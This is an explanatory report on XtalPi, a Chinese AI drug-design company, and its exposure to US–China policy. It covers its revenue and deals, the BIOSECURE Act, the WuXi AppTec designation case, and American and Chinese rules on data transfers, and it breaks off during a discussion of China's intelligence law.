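# XtalPi and the technology and biotech tensions between the United States and China

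## XtalPi's business in China and the United States

XtalPi Holdings Limited designs drug molecules and new materials using physics calculations, artificial intelligence and laboratory robots. Three physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started the company in Boston in 2015. It is now headquartered in Shenzhen, in southern China, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. Its customers include Pfizer and Eli Lilly.

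The US government now limits the sale of advanced chips to China and restricts some American investment in Chinese technology firms. The BIOSECURE Act of December 2025 also restricts federal money for work involving certain foreign biotech firms. XtalPi works mainly in China and earns money from American drug makers. Judging its exposure to these restrictions requires some knowledge of the company, because a law that could apply to XtalPi has not necessarily been applied to it.

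### What XtalPi sells

XtalPi's oldest product is crystal structure prediction. A drug's molecules can pack into a solid in more than one way, and the packing affects how a tablet dissolves and how long it keeps. Drug makers want to know the possible forms before choosing one, and XtalPi calculates them. In 2016 it entered a blind test run by Pfizer and predicted the structure accurately. The company, then called QuantumPharm, wrote in its 2023 application to list in Hong Kong that this result led to a long-term partnership with Pfizer. It also claimed a part in developing and producing Paxlovid, Pfizer's covid pill.

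The "quantum" in XtalPi's old name refers to quantum mechanics, the physics of electrons and atoms. It determines how atoms bond and how strongly one molecule sticks to another. A "first-principles" calculation starts from these physical laws rather than from a table of past experiments. XtalPi runs such calculations on ordinary cloud computers and does not build quantum computers.

The company has added AI models and robots to this core. The models propose molecules and predict their properties, robots make and test some of them, and the company uses the results to train the models. According to XtalPi's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), the company has more than 200 models, its software agents run over 10,000 synthesis experiments a week, and it serves 17 of the world's 20 largest drug makers. These are the company's own counts, and "serves" can cover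 anything from a single small order to a research partnership.

XtalPi earns revenue from two main lines of business. In drug discovery, it designs candidate molecules for clients, usually for an upfront fee followed by milestone payments, which the client owes only if the project reaches an agreed stage. This work brought in RMB537.9 million in 2025. The other line, which XtalPi calls "AI for Science intelligent solutions", sells robotic laboratory systems, made-to-order compounds and related services, and brought in RMB264.7 million. The difference matters somewhat in practice for a company caught between two governments, because a discovery client sends its project to XtalPi, whereas a buyer of robots installs XtalPi's machines on its own premises.

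### Offices, laboratories and the Hong Kong listing

XtalPi's *Interim Report 2025* (2025) lists a registered office in the Cayman Islands, a headquarters in the Futian district of Shenzhen and an office in Hong Kong. Many Chinese firms that raise money abroad use Cayman holding companies, and the registration is little indication of where XtalPi does its work.

Most of XtalPi's visible work happens in China. Its online timeline lists a computing and experimental research centre in Shenzhen and a pharmaceutical centre in Shanghai, both from 2021, and on the same page XtalPi claims more than 10,000 square metres of laboratory space. Subsidiaries in Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai hold Chinese high-technology tax status, according to the tax notes in the 2025 accounts. Outside China, XtalPi bought Liverpool ChiroChem, a chemistry company in Runcorn, England, with about 20 specialists, in June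 2025.

XtalPi's headcount has doubled in eighteen months, from 809 at the end of 2024 to 1,254 a year later and 1,623 by June 2026. The June 2026 figure comes from XtalPi's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The locations of the company's headquarters, laboratories and named subsidiaries suggest that most staff are in China, but XtalPi does not split these totals by country, and no published payroll figure confirms it.

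It is less clear what XtalPi does in the United States. XtalPi says it was founded in Boston and lists a "demo lab" there in 2023, which suggests a showroom for its automation equipment more than a research centre. The company's timeline, which ends in 2024, does not mention the laboratory again. Neither do its business reviews for 2025 and the first half of 2026, although they describe the much smaller Runcorn site in some detail. XtalPi still has American subsidiaries, since its 2026 tax notes give the US federal and state rates that apply to them. XtalPi (2026) issued a routine notice about its annual results from Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2026, but the matching notice in August came from Shenzhen (XtalPi, 2026). Datelines are weak evidence, and none of these sources establishes whether the Boston laboratory still operates or what its staff now do.

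XtalPi listed its shares in Hong Kong rather than in mainland China or the United States. Then called QuantumPharm, it applied in 2023 under Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's listing rules, a route for "specialist technology" companies that had opened earlier that year. It needed this route because it had made losses since it began and could not meet the exchange's ordinary financial tests. Its revenue was too small even for the standard version of Chapter 18C, so it listed as a "pre-commercial" company, a class that carries an explicit warning about the higher risk of failure. Trading began in June 2024. That September the shares joined Stock Connect, the trading link that lets investors in mainland China buy Hong Kong shares directly, and in November the company took its present name, according to its annual report for 2024.

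Chapter 18C allowed a loss-making company to list in Hong Kong. XtalPi does not explain in its 2025 results announcement why its founders preferred Hong Kong to New York. According to the application, the company did not register its shares under US securities law, so it could offer them in the United States only to large institutions or under some other exemption.

### Who pays XtalPi and who owns it

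XtalPi reports revenue by the customer's billing address. On that measure, the United States overtook mainland China in 2025 to become the company's largest market, with 57% of revenue, up from 30% the year before.

The whole of that jump came from one customer, listed in the accounts as Customer A, which paid RMB365.1 million in 2025. XtalPi gives the same figure for the first payment from DoveTree, an American start-up. The customer's billing address must have been in the United States, because no other region had enough revenue to include the payment in the first half of 2025, when XtalPi booked it.

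| Revenue by billing address, RMB million | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 without DoveTree | First half 2026 | First half 2026 without DoveTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 79.9 (30%) | 458.3 (57%) | 93.2 (21%) | 184.4 (47%) | 55.0 (21%) |
| Mainland China | 151.3 (57%) | 226.1 (28%) | 226.1 (52%) | 158.6 (40%) | 158.6 (60%) |
| Elsewhere | 35.2 (13%) | 118.2 (15%) | 118.2 (27%) | 50.7 (13%) | 50.7 (19%) |
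| Total | 266.4 | 802.6 | 437.5 | 393.6 | 264.2 |

XtalPi's American business that does not depend on one start-up makes up about a fifth of revenue and is growing more slowly than the rest. It rose by about 14% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from RMB48.2 million to RMB55.0 million, while revenue from mainland China doubled. Some of the mainland growth probably came from Shanghai Siwei, a medical technology company in which XtalPi bought a 90% stake for RMB250 million in May 2025.

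Billing addresses are an imperfect measure of XtalPi's political exposure. If an American drug maker's Shanghai office pays the invoice, the sale counts as Chinese, although a US rule that binds the parent company might still affect it. The share of revenue that depends on American companies could therefore be higher than a fifth, but XtalPi does not publish the figures needed to check.

XtalPi's profit depends on DoveTree more heavily than its revenue does. The company reported its first full-year profit in 2025, RMB134.6 million, and the DoveTree payment was 2.7 times as large. Paper gains on financial investments, which were larger still at RMB514.6 million, also raised that year's profit. In the first half of 2026, with a smaller DoveTree payment, XtalPi lost RMB224.9 million. It can afford such a loss, because at the end of June 2026 it held RMB8.67 billion in cash and similar assets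 against RMB2.99 billion of borrowings, most of that a convertible bond. A sudden loss of American customers would damage its growth and its chance of future milestone payments long before it threatened the company's survival.

Ownership is less well documented than revenue. In an announcement of 25 May 2026, XtalPi listed founders' shares and options equal to about 12.9% of its issued capital, though the founders may hold more. Earlier backers include Google and the Chinese internet company Tencent. Tencent's stake matters because the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025, and the legal effect on other firms depends partly on how closely they are tied to a company on the list. XtalPi's results announcement for 2025 has no table of shareholders. Percentages from before its stock market listing are out of date, because XtalPi raised RMB5.29 billion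 by selling new shares in 2025, which reduced the percentage held by every shareholder who did not buy more.

### Two American deals

Press coverage of XtalPi often starts with the size of its contracts, which can be misleading. The most extreme example is its agreement with DoveTree, a company founded by the Harvard chemist Gregory Verdine. XtalPi is developing small-molecule drugs for DoveTree against targets in cancer, autoimmune disease and neurological disorders. According to XtalPi's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), DoveTree was to pay $51.0 million initially and potentially another $49.0 million. It would pay up to $5.89 billion more if the drugs met regulatory and commercial milestones, along with single-digit percentage royalties on sales. The headline figure of $5.99 billion includes all of these payments except the royalties.

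XtalPi has received $70.0 million of this, a little over 1% of the headline figure: an initial $51.0 million, and $19.0 million in the first half of 2026. Julie Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post* in August 2025 that, according to XtalPi, DoveTree would pay the additional $49 million within six months, but ten months later $30 million of that had still not appeared in XtalPi's accounts. XtalPi says the second payment was the one stipulated in the final agreement and that the collaboration is going well. It does not discuss the shortfall, so outsiders cannot tell whether the schedule was revised, a payment is late or a condition was missed.

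Any payment of the remaining billions is a long way off. The most advanced DoveTree drug, a cancer treatment, is in the studies that precede an application to test it in people, and XtalPi expects that application in 2027. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. In judging XtalPi's exposure to American policy, it seems sensible to treat the $5.89 billion as possible income of unknown likelihood, and the $70 million as the money that policy could have interrupted so far.

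The agreement with Eli Lilly is smaller, but the two companies have worked together for longer. In November 2025 Ailux, the wholly owned XtalPi subsidiary that designs antibodies and other biological drugs, agreed to work for Lilly on bispecific antibodies, which bind two targets at once. Lilly chooses pairs of targets, and Ailux designs and improves candidates against them. Lilly can also use Ailux's design platform for its own research. XtalPi valued the agreement at up to $345 million and put the upfront payment and near-term milestones together "in the tens of millions of dollars". That means less than $100 million, so over $245 million depends on later success in research, regulation or sales. An earlier agreement with Lilly from 2023, for small-molecule drugs, had a headline value of $250 million.

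XtalPi has not published how much Lilly has paid it, but its accounts imply a rough upper limit. Companies must disclose any customer that provides more than 10% of revenue, and in 2025 only Customer A exceeded that share. XtalPi's total revenue from Lilly was therefore less than RMB80.3 million (about $11 million) that year and, by the same reasoning, less than about $6 million in the first half of 2026. Lilly could also have made advance payments that XtalPi had not yet counted as revenue, but XtalPi's balance of such payments from all customers was only RMB84.6 million in June 2026.

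Lilly also buys XtalPi's robots. In the first half of 2026 XtalPi delivered a system for storing and dispensing chemical compounds to Lilly's research centre in Shanghai, and it signed a contract for a second system that runs many chemical reactions in parallel. Each contract is worth at least RMB10 million. Lilly has its headquarters in Indianapolis, so XtalPi's sales to American drug makers include equipment that it installs in China.

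### What XtalPi says about working in both countries

In public, XtalPi treats its position between the two countries as a commercial advantage, and it has described operating in both as a way to use the best skills and resources each offers. When it announced the antibody deal, Jian Ma, its co-founder and chief executive, called Lilly "a key long-term partner for us" and spoke of a "deeply trusted relationship". In its *Voluntary Announcement Appointment of Chief Financial Officer* (2026), XtalPi introduced Zhou Feiran, who came from J.P. Morgan, and highlighted his knowledge of healthcare markets in China and the United States.

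XtalPi's 2025 results announcement opens with China's new five-year plan and its targets for AI. In it, XtalPi also reports winning first prize in the national finals of a competition hosted by the government's National Data Bureau. Its recent customers for laboratory equipment include a company owned by China's central government, and in 2026 it signed a battery research project with Peking University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of this is unusual for a Chinese technology firm, though readers in Washington may still notice it. XtalPi evidently writes for readers in Beijing and Hong Kong too.

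XtalPi's results documents contain almost nothing about tension between the two governments. Neither the full-year announcement for 2025 nor the business and financial reviews for the first half of 2026 mention it, although American customers supplied more than half of the revenue reported for 2025. In its formal warnings to investors, however, XtalPi lists trade tensions and technological and trade restrictions among the risks of working abroad, and names the United States and Europe as the main markets it wants to expand into. These general warnings do not estimate how much revenue XtalPi might lose because of a restriction.

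XtalPi's spending plans also hint at how it sees the problem. The company raised about HK$2.84 billion from its convertible bond in January 2026, and it lists building research and delivery sites, "domestic and international", among the uses of the money. A larger laboratory outside China would let it do more of its Western customers' work there, which some of them might eventually insist on. XtalPi has not named the countries where it plans to build.

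## The BIOSECURE Act and whether it could reach XtalPi

The BIOSECURE Act is the law most likely to make American drug makers ask for laboratories outside China. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 as section 851 of the annual defence authorisation law. It bars US agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". Agencies also may not hire contractors that use such equipment or services in their government work, or let recipients spend grant or loan money on them.

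A drug maker may still spend its own money on a company of concern for work unconnected with the government. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the government has designated XtalPi as one. It might later do so, because the tests for designation give officials broad discretion and XtalPi is clearly in the biotech business.

### From five named companies to none

The original bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2024, named five companies. WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics do contract research and manufacturing for drug makers, while BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics work in gene sequencing. Campbell and van der Kley suggest in *The final BIOSECURE Act* that these companies were chosen to make the American drug industry less dependent on Chinese contractors and to keep Americans' genetic data from helping Chinese competitors. The House passed the bill 306 to 81 with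 a grace period until 2032 (Yicai Global, *WuXi AppTec, Other Chinese Biotech Firms Drop as Biosecure Act Passes*), but it never became law.

The 2025 Act names no companies. It leaves the choice of companies to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, which must publish a list and review it at least once a year. Campbell and van der Kley argue that the government could use the Act to shut almost any Chinese biotech company out of the American market, though they saw no sign that the Trump administration intended to go that far.

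### The two routes to designation

One route is the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A company on that list becomes a company of concern if it is also "to any extent involved" in making, distributing, providing or procuring biotechnology equipment or services. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), in a case WuXi AppTec brought, sets out what the Pentagon must show before it lists a company. The company must do business of some kind and operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. It must also either contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion" or have a specified tie to one of several Chinese state bodies.

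Those bodies include the armed forces, the Ministry of State Security and the industry ministry. They also include SASAC, which supervises companies owned by the central government, and SASTIND, which coordinates weapons research. It is enough for any of them to own or control a company. Since December 2024, it has also been enough for a company to be "affiliated with" one of them, which Congress defined as a "close formal or informal association".

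XtalPi has American subsidiaries and customers, so it probably counts as operating in the United States. No public evidence shows that a listed state body controls it, but its ownership is poorly documented, so outsiders cannot rule out a small state holding.

Affiliation is harder to judge. An official seeking to list XtalPi could cite its equipment sale to a state-owned company or its battery project with Peking University. The Pentagon, in its case against WuXi AppTec, described the university as supervised by SASTIND. The official would still have to explain why an ordinary sale or a single research project amounts to a close association.

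OMB can also designate a company that is not on the Pentagon's list if the company meets three tests in the Act, quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The company must be subject to the "administrative governance structure, direction, control" of a foreign adversary's government, or operate on that government's behalf. It must also have some involvement in biotechnology equipment or services, and it must pose a risk to US national security.

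Whether the BIOSECURE Act could reach XtalPi depends largely on how the phrase "administrative governance structure" is read. Read narrowly, it covers state-run companies, and XtalPi does not appear to be one, but a broader reading might include any company that answers to Chinese regulators.

The security test is more specific. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law, Limiting Grants With “Biotechnology Companies of Concern”* (2025), lists ties to foreign military or intelligence agencies, giving human 'omic data (data on people's genes, proteins and similar features) to a foreign adversary's government, and collecting such data without consent. No public evidence shows that XtalPi has done any of this, and predicting how a small molecule forms crystals does not require patient data.

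The two routes also differ in how much warning a company gets. Before designating a company, OMB must tell it why, although OMB can withhold classified details, and the company then has 90 days to object. If it objects, OMB must give it a final decision before making the designation public. A company could therefore be contesting a designation now without the public knowing, though one listed in Hong Kong would probably have to disclose news that serious. The Act creates no such procedure for companies on the Pentagon's list, which have had to go to court to object.

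### Tencent's stake

Tencent has been on the Section 1260H list since January 2025, but its stake in XtalPi does not put XtalPi on the list too. To list XtalPi, the Pentagon would need to show that one of certain state bodies owns, controls or is closely associated with it. Tencent is not one of those bodies, so its stake could at most be part of the connection between one of them and XtalPi.

A minority stake is a weak link between a company and its shareholder under Section 1260H. In a case brought by the drone maker DJI, a federal judge ruled in September 2025 that ownership under that section requires "some level of control" and more than just holding shares. Other judges do not have to follow that reading, but it is the best guide available.

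The BIOSECURE Act extends a company's designation to its parents, subsidiaries and affiliates only if a foreign adversary's government directs or controls them, or if they act on that government's behalf. XtalPi would therefore not be designated automatically if OMB named Tencent. The same rule would apply to Ailux, XtalPi's antibody subsidiary, if OMB named XtalPi.

So, based on what is publicly known, the stake has no automatic legal effect. It may still matter in practice, because a cautious customer checking XtalPi's background will find that one of its shareholders is on a Pentagon list.

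### Whether the Act covers AI drug design and robots

The Act defines biotechnology equipment or services broadly. According to Latham & Watkins, the definition covers any machine or device used in research, development, production or analysis relating to biological material, as well as software, data storage, advice and consulting. OMB may add other services, devices or software that it considers appropriate, according to Baker McKenzie's client note *United States* (2026).

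The Act does not exempt AI drug design. Antibodies are biological molecules, so Ailux's antibody work falls within the Act's definition on almost any reading. Small-molecule drug discovery usually involves testing compounds on proteins or cells, so it probably falls within the definition too.

Whether the Act covers a robot depends on what the robot handles. It fairly clearly covers a machine that tests compounds on living cells. Its coverage is less clear for machines that store chemicals or run chemical reactions, like the two systems Eli Lilly ordered. Among XtalPi's drug services, crystal structure prediction has the strongest case for falling outside the Act.

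These distinctions would not protect XtalPi from designation, because involvement "to any extent" is enough. They would matter after designation, because the ban applies only to a designated company's biotechnology products, and a customer could argue that it was free to keep buying crystal predictions.

### What a designation would mean for a customer

An American drug maker might sell a heart drug to the Department of Veterans Affairs for its hospitals and also hire XtalPi to design a new cancer drug. If XtalPi is not designated, the Act does not affect this arrangement. It would not even stop the drug maker from paying XtalPi out of a federal grant.

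If the government had designated XtalPi and the ban were in force, the drug maker could keep its VA contract and keep working with XtalPi, as long as it paid for the cancer project itself and did not use XtalPi's services to supply the heart drug. It could not pay XtalPi from a federal grant.

The Act is harder to apply perhaps ten years later, when the cancer drug reaches the market and the drug maker wants to sell it to the VA. The Act forbids contractors to use a designated company's services "in performance of" a federal contract, which does not naturally describe drug design work that XtalPi finished about a decade earlier. OMB has not yet issued the guidance that might settle the point. Until it does, a careful drug maker may prefer a design company whose work doesn't raise this question.

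A drug maker also normally needs a VA contract before Medicaid and Medicare Part B, two public health insurance programmes, will pay for its drugs. But if the Act is the only thing preventing a contract and the drug maker has offered to comply with the VA's other terms, the VA can treat it as having met this requirement. The drug maker would then lose its VA sales but keep the much larger insurance market. An agency head can also waive the ban for up to a year, with one extension of 180 days.

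None of this would happen quickly. The dates below assume that each agency takes all the time allowed. They are based on the timetable in Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) and details from Latham & Watkins.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| OMB publishes its first list | One year from enactment | 18 December 2026 |
| OMB issues guidance | 180 days after the list | June 2027 |
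| Government changes its purchasing rules | One year after the guidance | June 2028 |
| Ban starts for companies on the Pentagon's list when the Act passed | 60 days after the rule change | August 2028 |
| Ban starts for companies designated later | 90 days after the rule change | September 2028 |
| Protection ends for existing contracts with companies designated later | Five years after the rule change | June 2033 |

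If XtalPi were designated, the later start date would apply, and its existing contracts would have the five-year protection. That protection also covers options already negotiated in those contracts, according to the law firm Sidley in *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). XtalPi's 2025 agreements with Lilly and DoveTree could therefore run for years after a designation, so the designation would hurt new business first.

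### Whether XtalPi is on any list

On the day the Act became law, nine Republican committee and subcommittee chairmen wrote to the Pentagon proposing additions to the Section 1260H list (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). Their letter has 17 entries, counting three WuXi companies as one. XtalPi is not among them, although the letter has sections on biotechnology, robotics and AI models. The biotech entries are the WuXi companies and GenScript, which makes genes and biological drugs for other firms. The lawmakers cited GenScript's internal Communist Party committee and a conference it had hosted with a defence university. If officials accepted such evidence, many more Chinese companies would be at risk of being listed.

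The Pentagon expanded its list to 188 entities on 8 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *US–China life sciences policy developments* (2026). Ropes & Gray names WuXi AppTec, BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics as biotech companies on the list, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* adds Novogene, a gene-sequencing company. Neither firm reproduces all 188 names, so XtalPi could be on the list even though they don't mention it. It probably isn't, because a listing would have been important news for shareholders, and XtalPi's review of the first half of 2026, published in August, does not mention one.

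OMB's first list under the BIOSECURE Act is due by 18 December 2026. In early December there was no report that it had appeared.

### The WuXi AppTec case

WuXi AppTec's experience in the summer of 2026 is the best available guide to what a listing might do to XtalPi. The Pentagon listed the company on 8 June, justifying the decision in one sentence that said SASAC indirectly owned it and that it was indirectly affiliated with SASTIND and the Chinese army. WuXi called the designation "mistaken and baseless" (Serebrov, *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*) and sued three days later. Chief Judge James Boasberg found all three grounds probably unsound and on 7 August granted a preliminary injunction, which suspended the designation while the case continued.

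The Pentagon had based its ownership claim on an investment fund belonging to AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker. It said the fund held 5.32% of WuXi, a reading Boasberg called "flat-out wrong". In fact, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund, and WuXi calculated that the holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company.

For its claim about SASTIND, the Pentagon said that WuXi had received approval for drug studies at hospitals affiliated with five universities and had conducted them in partnership with the universities. But the Chinese government document it relied on lists WuXi only as a third-party laboratory. Other organisations, mostly global drug companies, had applied for the approvals. The University of Michigan was one of the applicants, and Boasberg remarked that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too. The claim about the army depended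 on a single entry in the same document, for a Novo Nordisk study at a military hospital, and had the same flaw.

Within weeks of the listing, some of WuXi's customers had paused or cancelled projects and a supplier had suspended shipments, although the BIOSECURE ban was still about two years away and OMB had not designated WuXi. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the customers' behaviour rational, since a company that expects to have to leave a supplier has good reason to start early.

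In November the Pentagon took WuXi off the list to comply with the injunction. The official notice says the removal was "without prejudice to relisting", as Zhang (2026) reported in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Boasberg did not find that WuXi posed no risk, and he left the Pentagon free to list it again if it described the evidence accurately. OMB could also still designate WuXi by the second route. Barrie (2026), in *Pentagon drops WuXi AppTec from Chinese military company list*, therefore goes too far in taking the removal to mean that WuXi would face no further national security repercussions.

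XtalPi and WuXi are both Chinese drug contractors, but they differ in size and in the work they do. WuXi had revenue of $6.7 billion, roughly sixty times XtalPi's in 2025, and about 70% of it came from American customers. It has six American sites with about 450 staff. WuXi manufactures drugs on a large scale, while XtalPi mainly helps to find and design them. If WuXi stopped work, an American hospital could run short of a medicine, whereas losing XtalPi would mostly delay drugs that are years from approval.

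XtalPi's customers could probably leave more easily than WuXi's, though. A drug maker that moves its manufacturing from WuXi may have to validate its processes again and make new submissions to the US drug regulator. An early design project has fewer such obstacles to switching. XtalPi is a less obvious target than WuXi, but if the Pentagon did list it, its customers might leave faster.

### The argument over Chinese suppliers

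Supporters of the restrictions fear first that China could use biotech platforms and laboratory equipment to obtain Americans' genetic information, a concern that the National Law Review describes as part of the Act's rationale. MGI responded to the 2024 bill by saying that it sells machines, has no access to patients' genetic data and leaves customers in control of the data they generate. It cited a review by outside consultants, which is some evidence, but limited because MGI chose them. The concern about genetic data applies less to a company that designs molecules, as XtalPi does, than to one that sequences genomes.

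The argument about dependence applies to XtalPi more directly. Campbell and van der Kley cite a 2024 survey by the American biotech industry's trade association, in which 79% of members had at least one contract with a Chinese research or manufacturing partner. Jason Kelly, chief executive of the American biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, warned in November 2026 that the United States was "rapidly offshoring" a technology important to national security. His remarks appear in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026). Ginkgo sells laboratory services and stands to gain if Chinese rivals lose access, though that doesn't make Kelly wrong. On his view, the United States loses expertise by buying advanced drug design from Shenzhen, even if no patient data changes hands and no medicine runs short.

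Critics answer that American patients and small companies would bear the cost. Small biotech firms use Chinese contractors because they are much cheaper, and Campbell and van der Kley expect a rush to other suppliers to raise prices and lengthen waits. BGI Group (2025), which has an obvious interest, made a similar point about healthcare costs the day after the Act became law. Kelly replies that rebuilding the industry during a conflict would cost far more. The long timetable also partly addresses the objection by giving companies years to find alternatives, though it can't make those alternatives cheap.

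Critics also complain that the government's evidence is poor, and the WuXi ruling gives them good reason to. Garguilo (2026), who edits the trade publication *Outsourced Pharma*, welcomed the ruling as adding "a little sanity" but noted that WuXi had not won its case. Supporters can point out that DJI lost its own challenge in 2025, so a listing can survive in court. The WuXi ruling is a stronger argument against careless designations than against the policy itself. But a company may lose its customers before a court corrects a mistaken listing.

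XtalPi appears not to have joined this argument publicly. WuXi AppTec, BGI and MGI all issued statements when Congress or the Pentagon singled them out, but neither has singled out XtalPi. Its closest statement on the subject is a general warning to investors, which does not refer specifically to the Act.

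## Data transfers and research ties

The BIOSECURE Act can restrict XtalPi's American business only if officials designate the company. A Justice Department rule on Americans' sensitive personal data applies without a designation, because it covers any foreign company based in China. The rule has probably had little effect on XtalPi so far, because it protects data about people, and drug makers mostly send XtalPi data about molecules.

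### What clients send to XtalPi

A client that orders a crystal structure prediction sends XtalPi the structure of its molecule. Until the patent application becomes public, that structure may be one of the client's most valuable secrets. In a drug discovery project, the client also reveals the target, usually a protein that the drug should act on in the body. DoveTree selects the targets under its agreement with XtalPi, according to MedPath's *XtalPi Secures $100 Million Partnership with Harvard's Gregory Verdine*. A list of those targets would show a competitor which diseases DoveTree is pursuing and how. The two sides also exchange laboratory results, such as how tightly each compound binds to the target, but neither these results nor the structures and targets identify a patient.

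The data XtalPi describes as its own are also mostly about chemistry and proteins. In its 2025 results, XtalPi mentions a model trained on over a million past modifications to molecules, a collection of chemical reactions from patents and a database of antibody sequences. QuantumPharm's *Application Proof*, the 2023 listing document, lists the "data assets" from its computing and laboratory work among the company's strengths. These descriptions do not make clear whether one client's results help train models that XtalPi then uses for another client, which depends on contracts that are not public.

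XtalPi could obtain patient data through newer parts of its business. Shanghai Siwei, the medical technology company it bought in 2025, may well hold records of patients, presumably Chinese. XtalPi has also set up a venture to build a "virtual cell", a computer model of how cells behave, and such models are often trained on measurements of gene activity. It is not clear that either business uses data on Americans.

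XtalPi's 2025 results contain only one remark about where data stay. The company claims that its language model for reading scientific documents has an advantage in "data localization" and that "data remains within domain", which probably means that documents stay inside an organisation's own computer systems. The remark covers only that model and doesn't specify a country. An American client concerned about where its data go would need a contract specifying where XtalPi keeps the client's files, who can open them and whether XtalPi may train models on them.

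### The American rule on personal data

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect on 8 April 2025. It was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. The rule limits what Americans may share with a "covered person", which includes any foreign company with its principal place of business in China or Hong Kong. XtalPi is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Shenzhen, so it almost certainly qualifies. A foreign company at least half owned by XtalPi also qualifies, so moving a project to XtalPi's chemistry subsidiary in England would not avoid the rule.

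The rule treats commercial dealings with a covered person in three ways:

- An American may not sell or license bulk sensitive personal data to a covered person.
- An American may not make any vendor, employment or investment agreement that gives a covered person access to bulk human 'omic data, or to human samples that could yield it.
- An American may hire a covered person to work with other bulk personal data, such as health records, after meeting federal security requirements.

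"Bulk" means data on more than 100 Americans for genome sequences, 1,000 for other 'omic data (including gene activity) and 10,000 for health data. The count covers everything the same two parties share over 12 months, so splitting a file into batches does not avoid the threshold. Removing names or encrypting the data does not avoid it either. Data that anyone can lawfully download from an open repository do not count.

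These duties fall mainly on the American client, which breaks the rule if it knew or should have known what it was sharing. A foreign company can also break the rule by causing a violation.

Several exemptions matter to drug makers. A company may send de-identified patient data to a Chinese regulator that requires them for a drug's approval, but it may not use this exemption to hire a Chinese firm merely to organise the files. Transfers that are an ordinary part of clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are also exempt, as is work under a federal grant. In one of the rule's examples, a hospital with a federal grant for genetic research lawfully gives a Chinese laboratory bulk genomic data that it could not have shared if the research were privately funded. The agency that awards the grant can still forbid such sharing.

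### Chinese rules on data leaving the country

China also guards its citizens' genetic data. Under regulations from 2019, foreign organisations may not collect China's human genetic resources on Chinese soil or send them abroad. They need a Chinese partner, and joint research generally needs official approval or registration. A Chinese organisation that shares genetic information with a foreign one must first notify the authorities and give them a copy. Under rules from 2023, sharing genome or exome sequences from more than 500 people requires a security review. (An exome is the part of the genome that codes for proteins.)

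The 2023 rules count a company as foreign if foreigners hold at least half of it. XtalPi's Cayman parent could therefore complicate the company's genetic research in China, even though its founders and headquarters are Chinese.

Separate laws govern all kinds of personal data. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment to export sensitive personal data, such as health data, on 10,000 or more people in a year. Smaller exports of such data usually require a standard contract or a certificate. The rules exempt personal data that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends back, as long as the company adds no personal data from China or data that the state classes as "important".

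### A Boston biotech with two files

A biotech company in Boston could send XtalPi 5,000 molecular structures and ask which would make the best drug without falling under the American data rule. The rule excludes data that do not relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so the number and secrecy of the structures would not matter. Chinese personal data law would not stop XtalPi from returning its answer either.

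The company then wants to send gene-activity data on 1,500 American patients so that XtalPi can look for a better target. If the data cover gene activity across the whole genome, they are human 'omic data on more than 1,000 people, and the transfer is illegal. A test of a few genes for a patient's own care would not count as 'omic data. The lower limit for genomic data, 100 people, might apply to the raw files, because the usual method of measuring gene activity also reads stretches of genetic sequence.

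Small changes to the facts produce different answers under the American rule.

| What the biotech sends to Shenzhen | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 secret molecular structures | Outside the rule |
| Genome-wide gene activity, 1,500 American patients, for drug discovery | Banned |
| The same data on 900 patients | Below the threshold |
| The same data on 1,500 patients, as an ordinary part of an FDA-regulated trial | Exempt |
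| Genome sequences of 150 American patients, for drug discovery | Banned |
| Health records of 12,000 American patients, for XtalPi to analyse | Allowed with the security requirements |

The company could instead give the data on 1,500 patients to an American subsidiary of XtalPi. The Department of Justice treats a subsidiary organised solely under US law as American, even if its parent is Chinese, unless the government designates it individually. The subsidiary's staff in the United States could analyse the data but could not give colleagues in Shenzhen access to them. The exemption for transfers within a corporate group covers payroll and customer support but not research.

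The subsidiary could probably still tell colleagues in Shenzhen which protein looked promising, because that conclusion does not relate to any individual. It would have to be more careful about sharing an AI model trained on the patient data. In another of the rule's examples, an American subsidiary breaks the law by licensing its parent a chatbot that can reproduce the health data used to train it.

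XtalPi's website lists an office in Somerville, near Boston. The listing does not show whether the office has the scientists or computers for such a project.

### Whether China could compel disclosure

One argument for keeping data away from Chinese companies is that the Chinese government could force them to hand it over. Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, made the argument in a June 2026 letter to the US energy secretary about Chinese scientists at national laboratories. They said China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese citizens to cooperate with intelligence services when called upon, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026).

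The law's text largely supports them. Article 7 of the 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes.

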